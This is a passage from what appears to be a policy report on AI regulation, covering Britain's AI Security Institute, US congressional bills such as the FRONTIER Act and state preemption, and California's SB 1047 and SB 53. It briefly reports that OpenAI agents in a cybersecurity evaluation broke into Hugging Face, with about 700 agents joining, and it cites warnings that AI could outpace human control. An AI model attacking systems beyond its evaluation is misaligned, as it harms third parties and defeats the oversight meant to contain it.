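While ministers delayed, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced his own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It was a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a member of Parliament who is not a minister. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but lapsed in the Commons when Parliament dissolved for the election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it lapsed again when that session ended in spring 2026.

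The bill would have required the secretary of state to create an AI Authority. Most of the Authority's work would have been coordination, such as checking that regulators took AI into account, looking for gaps between them and accrediting independent auditors. Ministers would also have had to write regulations requiring developers to give the Authority a record of the third-party data used in training, and businesses to open their systems to the accredited auditors. Once made, these regulations would have created versions of two of the six powers, to demand information and to compel testing.

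A private member's bill rarely becomes law unless the government finds time for it in the Commons, and neither government found time for Holmes's. Britain has fewer veto points than the United States, but the government's control of Commons time is a very strong one. No committee had to reject Holmes's Authority, and its merits had little to do with its failure.

Holmes then secured a short debate in the Lords on 4 June 2026. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposed a single AI regulator but wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles. He asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, why the government had dropped its commitment to legislate. She answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators understand the risks in their own sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

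That is the usual argument for relying on existing regulators, and it doesn't explain the change Harper asked about. The manifesto had promised rules for a handful of frontier developers, whom no sector regulator supervises. Human rights committee members had also heard rumours that Britain was leaning towards the United States to secure a technology deal. Narayan told them that Britain was working with many other countries too. No minister has publicly explained why the bill disappeared.

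The only new bill Lloyd offered was the government's regulating for growth bill, which would let businesses test new products in supervised trials called sandboxes.

### Access by agreement

Voluntary access has produced results. Lloyd told the Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, twelve days later, a minister said the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

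The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, accepted most of this in a July 2026 report but still thought the arrangement inadequate. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises its argument that the AI Security Institute had built world-class technical capacity but depended on companies' cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action. In its view, officials could therefore find a risk but have no means of preventing the harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when harms appeared.

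According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported two months later that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons. The critics had warned that a company could do this. One report about one model doesn't show that access had collapsed, but it weakens Narayan's February argument, which treated good access as settled.

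### A new host and a second taskforce

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Within days he broke up the science and technology department, which had housed the institute since its creation, and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Two days later the department's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) placed it more specifically in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. At the end of November the institute's website footer still named the old department.

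The same office houses a new AI Taskforce, unrelated to the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports to the prime minister, while Narayan leads it and now attends Cabinet. Its remit is to carry out the government's AI strategy, spread AI through public services and find economic growth. The taskforce has a broader remit than the institute and a different outlook. The move could help the institute by letting its warnings reach decision-makers more directly. It could also leave the institute with limited influence in an office focused mainly on AI adoption.

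Jade Leung stepped back as the institute's chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Members of Parliament had some trouble reaching the institute in its new home. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet its staff. On 7 September the committee complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that nobody had confirmed the request until that week (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). A delay over the summer may mean very little, but no law sets out what the institute owes to Parliament.

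By the end of 2026, the institute had changed its name, its host department, some of its leaders and part of its mission. It had also lasted through three prime ministers from two parties, any of whom could have closed it by executive decision. Harper praised it from the Conservative benches in June, and Burnham later credited Sunak with founding it. Howell and Lewis's work suggests that such a body would change easily to suit whoever is in charge, and it has. Critics of the executive route fear that bodies created this way can easily be undone, which happened to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation but hasn't happened to the institute.

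The most likely reason the institute has survived is that its staff can test frontier models and companies are willing to let them, a combination ministers can't easily find elsewhere. Its lack of powers may also help, because companies have little reason to lobby for its closure, though the same lack of powers didn't protect the centre.

### Calls for a regulator in autumn 2026

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. In UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee described the existing law as patchy and confused, argued that AI developers could too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and called for a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a single regulator with the "teeth" to enforce the rules (Joint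 Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

This body would have been broader than the one the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted, covering the whole life of AI systems, including everyday uses. The proposal was therefore easier to answer. On 28 September, a minister in the Lords repeated that existing regulators handle most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In its formal response to the committee on 20 November, the government again stressed the role of specialist regulators.

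Narayan's statements varied that autumn. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee that the full range of interventions was under consideration. At the Labour conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the minister was overstating the position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but this does not amount to a ban on developing a model.

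By 12 October the line had become "We will legislate wherever necessary". In that speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier factory laws had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The history is sound, but it's an awkward precedent for his policy, because an act of Parliament created the inspectors' posts and let them enter mills and make rules. The institute has the kind of expertise the state lacked under the earlier factory laws, but it has no law to enforce.

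The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up that point on 18 November. Its members praised the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, noted that it "is not a regulator", and listed ten gaps in the British framework. Officials have no statutory right of access to models, companies have no duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee thought that a government accountable to Parliament had to decide which risks to accept.

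Eleven days later the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told Burnham in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

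Burnham read from the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, 30 November, and published it that afternoon. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, posted the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The prime minister set out four principles: humans must be able to control AI and intervene, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve good ends. Byrne said these echoed his committee's report.

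The principles overlap with the committee's list of gaps, but the means differ. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that, when asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, and that the government has set no timetable for a bill. The target for the compact is a summit in November 2027, although Burnham accepted that governments might have to act sooner.

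One good reason to start abroad is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a British rule might only delay a model's release in Britain. But Britain could require access for testing as a condition of sale without waiting for the G20, and Burnham's reply didn't explain why it should wait.

The episode shows that a small testing body can have influence when it is close to the prime minister. The institute's letter changed what Burnham said in public within a day. The letter became public because he asked the institute to publish it. Nothing suggests that he or his predecessors have suppressed a warning, but no law entitles the institute to publish one against a prime minister's wishes. Howell and Lewis found this kind of control in American agencies without statutes.

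### The institute's score on the six powers

The institute has none of the six powers.

| Power | Does the institute have it? | What exists in Britain instead |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | No | Companies share what they choose to share |
| Compel testing | No | Testing by agreement, often before release |
| License or approve | No | No approval stage for frontier models |
| Block or withdraw a model | No | Sector regulators, acting mostly after release |
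| Fine | No | Fines from other regulators, such as the data protection authority, under their own laws |
| Make binding rules | No | Proposed technical standards, which the institute publishes for discussion |

Other British regulators don't fill the gap in the fourth row. In February, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which of them could stop an AI system's deployment over risks in its design. He cited the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025's conditions on automated decisions, and said that most other regimes check compliance afterwards.

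Some supporters of the AI Security Institute don't want it to have regulatory powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making it an independent body at arm's length from ministers, and argues that turning it into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical adviser. Companies may well be more candid with a tester that can't punish them. A separate regulator, which the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for, would meet much of that objection, because the AI Security Institute could go on testing while another body gave the orders. Companies would probably still be somewhat less candid if they knew that the findings could lead to a ban.

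Even if the government wrote the institute into law, as it promised in January 2025, every row of the table would stay the same, and Anthropic could still decline to hand over a model. The table would change only if the government kept its other promise, to set binding rules for the companies, and put someone in charge of enforcing them.

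## Passing a bill: the proposals in the US Congress

British ministers who want binding rules for AI companies usually have the votes to pass them, but the American sponsor of a bill needs the consent of people who may belong to the other party or have other priorities. None of the eight proposals in the table below has reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

### The path of a bill

A bill goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get one. In the House, the Speaker and the majority leader choose which bills come to the floor, where a simple majority is enough to pass them. In the Senate, the majority leader sets the schedule, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can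 override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Sponsors can sometimes avoid part of this path by adding a proposal to a bill that Congress feels it must pass, such as the annual defence bill. They can also use a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but has to concern taxes and spending.

| Proposal | Host | Main powers | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|
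| FUTURE of AI Act (2017) | Commerce Department | None, advice only | Referred to committee |
| Digital Platform Commission Act (2022, 2023) | New independent commission | Rules, investigations, fines | Referred to committee, twice |
| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (2023) | New independent commission | Licences for the largest platforms, rules, fines | Referred to committee |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | New independent body | Licences, audits | Never became a bill |
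| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Commerce Department | Review of new models, power to prohibit release, fines | Referred to committee, lapsed in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | Compulsory testing, access to code and weights, fines | In committee; sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Commerce Department | Rules, licences for outside assessors, temporary suspension of models | In committee |
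| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | New cabinet department | Approval before release | Introduced in September 2026 |

### Stopped in committee, 2017 to 2025

The FUTURE of AI Act, introduced in 2017 by Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative John Delaney, proposed little more than a committee of academics, company staff, civil-society groups and unions to advise the Commerce Secretary. Even this modest bill never left congressional committee. Three years later, Congress created a similar body, the National AI Advisory Committee, as part of the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed the defence bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him. The idea had hardly changed, but it was now part of a bill that Congress was determined to pass.

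Senator Michael Bennet asked for far more. His bill would have created a platform commission that could write rules, investigate companies and fine them, with five members nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Ten weeks after he reintroduced the bill in 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed their own commission, which would have required the largest platforms to hold a revocable licence. The rival commissions would have regulated much the same companies, and neither bill left committee.

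Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their licensing framework that September. It would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models, and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body that could audit them. The senators had gained publicity in May, when the Judiciary subcommittee they led heard Sam Altman endorse licensing. But a bill to license an industry would probably have gone to another committee, whose agenda they did not control.

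Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited executives, researchers and campaigners to closed meetings with senators, called AI Insight Forums. In 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap that left the drafting of bills to the committees. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run an AI policy research group and objected to the meetings at the time, call the secrecy a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). Secrecy may have weakened public pressure, but it can't fully explain why proposals stalled, because Altman testified in public and the licensing plan he endorsed stalled too.

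Mitt Romney and three other senators published an outline in April 2024 that left open where to house AI oversight, with a new agency among the options. By December they had chosen an office in the Commerce Department and gained a fifth sponsor. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee with about two weeks left in that Congress, and Romney was retiring. Introduced so late, the bill could only set out a position for someone else to take up.

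Bills that started earlier and won committee approval did no better that winter. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved several AI bills, some of which would have put the US institute into law (Future of Life Institute, *AI Primer for Congress*, 2025). Cantwell, then the committee's chair, later said that seven of its bills "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the session between an election and the next Congress (IAPP, *A view from DC*).

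Congress can pass AI bills. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and has the Federal Trade Commission enforce that requirement. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make them. Neither bill required a new agency. That may have helped, but both also addressed harms with obvious victims and had few open opponents, so they are weak evidence on whether proposing a new agency makes a bill fail.

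### Preemption as a bargaining problem

Many AI companies want preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Supporters of a federal regulator can offer preemption in exchange for federal duties on the companies and an official to enforce them.

A trade like this works only if both sides prefer it to no deal. Without a deal, safety advocates keep the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for frontier developers, and they may get such laws passed in more states. The companies have to follow those laws, but no federal regulator can order them to hold a model back. Each new state law lets advocates demand more and makes the companies more eager to settle.

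In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws without offering anything in return. The House put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws into its budget reconciliation bill. Senator Ted Cruz, the new chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it would fit the reconciliation rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once it was clear the moratorium would fail. Still, it failed in a Senate that Republicans controlled, on a bill that needed only a simple majority.

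Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the defence bill but gave up on that too. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. An executive order can't override a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law breaks the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal one. Trump was trying to leave the advocates worse off without a deal, so that they would accept less in return for giving up state laws.

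The president also wanted a federal statute, for which he needed Congress. Cruz called preemption an important priority of the president's but added, "We'll see where the votes are in Congress", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined four colleagues in releasing a discussion draft that tried to put the trade into a single bill. The 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, Congress would have imposed a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still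 have regulated how people use AI.

Trahan's office wrote that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. California would also have lost a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content.

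Advocates thought the draft offered too little in exchange for preempting state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal standards a maximum for state laws instead of a minimum. His group was already running advertisements against it in Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought the draft fell short of this because states had gone much further on child safety and consumer protection. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

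The bargain was lopsided because the draft would have displaced state laws on AI development but put federal duties on only part of that subject. A state that wanted to regulate training data would have lost the authority to do so without getting any federal rules on training data in return.

Trump had meanwhile given Congress a reason to wait, since members who didn't want a statute could now point to something the government was already doing. Days before the draft came out, he signed an order for voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. The order also called for a clearinghouse through which agencies and AI developers would find and fix software flaws together, according to the law firm Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Companies' participation in the clearinghouse is also voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order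 sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the revised bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors had narrowed the preemption provisions and dropped many others.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
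| Federal body | The existing US institute | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | New state duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Large developers | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
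| Whistleblower protection | A full title | None |
| Renewal of a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information | Included | Not included |

In its section-by-section summary, Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the new preemption clause as matching "the governance functions the Act occupies". States would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors and their rules for companies that deploy AI. This comes close to what Steinhauser had asked for, because Congress would displace state law only where it imposed a federal duty on the same subject. State attorneys general could also choose to receive developers' safety reports and could themselves sue for the fines. Some advocates who had criticised the draft came to support the bill, and Trahan's office soon listed endorsements from independent safety organisations and industry.

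The duties rise with a company's size. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. A developer in the large tier must also publish a risk plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan. Companies in a third tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed outside assessor who has access to unredacted records at any time. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can then suspend the model.

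Besides uniform state rules, the bill would give companies some protection from federal intervention. The suspension order would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, ten times the bill's other fines.

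In a less obvious concession, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Under Secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back in. This could matter within a few years, because Epoch AI and others have measured steep falls in the cost of reaching a given level of performance.

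Timing remains a problem because large developers would have at least a year to publish their plans, and even the Under Secretary's main rules could take 180 days. If the preemption clause took effect immediately, states would lose working laws to an office that might not yet have any staff. The office would also depend on an administration that has shown little interest in regulating AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal replacement might not survive review.

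The same post criticizes the loss of the whistleblower title, whose protections would have covered the whole industry and which companies couldn't have made employees waive. The July bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but an employee who did so could still be fired. On 19 November Trahan released a revision that includes an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which would partly address the complaint in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

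### The Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings

In July 2026, between the draft and the bill's first summer recess, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Events of this kind often lead to the creation of regulators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

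The break-in changed what some members wanted from the bill. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, pushed for a markup in September and new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten human existence. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had quit Anthropic and warned of an industry-wide rush to build systems that can improve themselves. Within about a week, several bills gained momentum. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their evaluation bill, S.2938, and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill, written with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, to require a human-operated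 kill switch in AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes these efforts and a new caucus for AI small businesses that wants to start work on a federal framework.

On 16 September seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to its leaders asking for urgent legislation, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and noted that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. They also asked for committees to quickly take up bills like the FRONTIER Act, which was not among those approved.

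Neither chamber held a vote. In the House, the immediate reason was that the Speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled the chamber would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Members usually get around a Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign it, but the bill must first have spent 30 legislative days in committee. The FRONTIER Act was less than two months old, and the House had been in its August recess for much of that time.

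The president was against it too. The day before the Hawley–Blumenthal letter became public, Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Republican leaders had little reason to spend the last days before an election on a bill that would have needed 60 votes in the Senate and that their own president might then veto.

Solender suggests that the parties still cooperate in crises, and points to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety laws that Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. President Biden supported all three. The drug deaths of 1937 also influenced a Congress and a president who were already considering a stronger drug law. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and happened under a president who opposed new rules, so it is unsurprising that it led to letters and amendments but no law. Incidents may still matter, since by November senators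 were discussing a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, which the July bill does not contain.

Congress also had too many competing proposals. In September, a senator who wanted Congress to act could support an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, a new official in Commerce, a kill switch, or the cabinet department that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed that month. These plans would put different departments in charge, and passing two of them could create a conflict. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department run a testing scheme, while the FRONTIER Act would leave emergency restrictions to Commerce alone.

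### Anthropic's draft and Cantwell's framework

More proposals appeared in October, starting with a leaked draft bill from Anthropic. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not license outside evaluators, and it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

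Anthropic's proposal differs from Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act mainly in who has to go to court. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards, while Anthropic's proposal would require the government to win in court before it could stop anything. That would protect companies against careless or politically motivated orders, which are a reasonable worry. But a court case takes time, and there is little time when a risk is imminent.

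Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Although Anthropic had publicly asked for regulation, it faced the same objection that Trahan had faced in June. A company that circulates its own text also shows the other side how little it would accept.

Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out a framework of her own that month. She and the Republican Mike Rounds also wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs Trump's task force on superintelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defence, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The letter is a sign that even a senator with a framework expected the administration to act before Congress.

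### Which committee would own an AI agency

A sponsor who chooses a host department for a new body also chooses which committees will oversee it. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees NIST, the Federal Trade Commission and the White House science office, so an AI office in the Commerce Department would fall under its jurisdiction. An evaluation programme in the Energy Department would give other committees a claim to oversight.

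The House divides the subject among its committees differently. Its Science Committee, where Obernolte chairs a subcommittee, approved his bill to codify the US institute in June, Roll Call reported. His FRONTIER Act seems to fall under a different committee, since it would require yearly reports on the market for outside assessors to go to House Energy and Commerce, where Trahan sits, and to Senate Commerce, but not to House Science. If Congress passed both of Obernolte's bills as written, the Commerce Department would have one AI body that tests models and another that regulates developers, overseen by different House committees.

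Party leaders know about the overlap. In December 2025, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, set up a party commission on AI and made the senior Democrats on both committees ex officio co-chairs alongside three other members, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025), from Representative Lofgren's office. A one-party commission can study a subject and settle disputes over jurisdiction, but it can't send a bill to the floor.

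Several Democrats would go further and create a special committee. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on 29 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego, citing Coxon's resignation, asked the leaders of both parties to create one at the start of the next Congress (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Lieu privately pitched a House version to Democratic leaders.

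Whether a select committee would help depends on the powers that its founding resolution grants. Many can only investigate, but in June 2002 the House created one to assemble the bill for a Department of Homeland Security. The standing committees sent in their recommendations, the select committee settled the differences, and the bill became law that November. President George W. Bush had asked for the department, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had happened less than a year before the committee was created. A select committee on AI might not work as fast, but the precedent shows how Congress can create a new agency when a dozen committees claim jurisdiction over it.

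Senator John Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a more cautious version of the idea on 19 November. He suggested a select committee that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees", which sounds like a committee without authority over bills. He wanted it to have real resources and wanted Democrats to gain credit for it with voters.

### The Congress that convenes in January 2027

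Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that lapse with the old Congress.

AI has become an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats as debating how to set up guardrails quickly. In a letter to Hickenlooper, Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer, proposed advancing existing bipartisan bills, including mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and setting up a joint committee to write more. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body inside Congress that closed in 1995. A spokesperson for Schumer promised "comprehensive legislation" and said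 he had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs. One count had 16 senators backing Schumer and six backing Van Hollen, with most undecided (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

Neither man's plan, as Giella describes it, includes a new federal regulator. Van Hollen's advisory office comes closest. It would work for Congress and so would be safe from a hostile president, but it would have no authority over companies.

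The two approaches differ mainly in who would write the bill. Schumer's would leave more to the standing committees, and Cantwell is next in line to chair Senate Commerce. If she took over, Cruz, the Senate's leading supporter of preemption, would lose control of the committee's agenda. A joint committee could work out one text for both chambers, but the committees that already have jurisdiction would have to allow this.

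Even if Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, the most Hickenlooper expects, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill and eleven to override a veto. Trump's position isn't settled. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). About two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

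Preemption is the obvious thing to trade for Trump's signature, since he wants it and only Congress can give it to him. But the Democrats who would have to vote for it may decide that a weak federal office run by his appointees isn't worth the trade. State laws will stay in force if Congress does nothing, and a friendlier president might take office in January 2029. Hickenlooper, however, doubts that voters will reward a party for waiting, and he told his colleagues in his letter that they have a "two-year audition" before the presidential election.

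## Choosing between a new agency and an existing department: California, New York, Canada and Spain

If Congress does nothing, the states will keep writing America's rules for frontier developers. California considered creating a new body to enforce its rules but gave the work to existing offices. New York put a new AI office inside its financial regulator. Canada planned a commissioner inside its industry ministry, and Spain founded a separate agency before the law it was meant to enforce existed.

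### California's shrinking agency

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1.

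A new Frontier Model Division would have run the scheme from inside the Government Operations Agency, which handles the state's own administration. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed putting a five-member Board of Frontier Models above the division. In August Wiener accepted amendments that removed the division. The amendments, some of which Anthropic had suggested, were meant to reduce the AI industry's opposition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers had passed by 29 August, split the division's work among other bodies.

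| Task | June 2024 version | Version the legislature passed |
|---|---|---|
| Receive compliance statements and incident reports | Division | Attorney General |
| Accredit outside auditors | Division | Nobody, though the agency would write rules for audits |
| Update the computing threshold | Division | Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Charge developers fees | Division | Nobody |
| Sue developers | Attorney General | Attorney General |

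The Board grew to nine members, but it had little left to do except approve the regulations and guidance that the agency wrote. The governor would have appointed five of the nine and could have dismissed them and the Board's executive officer at any time. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, so the seat for the AI industry would probably have gone to someone from a firm too small for the law to cover.

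Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions the Board once, to describe it, and doesn't object to it. Newsom objected to the bill covering only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this risked creating a "false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't take into account whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data.

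The first objection had some merit. The agency could have changed the computing threshold every year, but the statute itself fixed the $100 million minimum, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence, and he named the US institute as one body developing evidence-based guidance.

The veto is weak evidence that the bill failed because it proposed a new agency. Wiener had already removed most of the agency's work, and Newsom rejected what remained for other reasons. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state. Their June 2025 report favoured public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener revised his next bill,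 SB 53, around similar ideas.

California's SB 53 relies on existing state offices and created no new regulator. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, follow them, and report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. The Attorney General enforces the penalties. The Department of Technology advises each year on whether the law's definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them.

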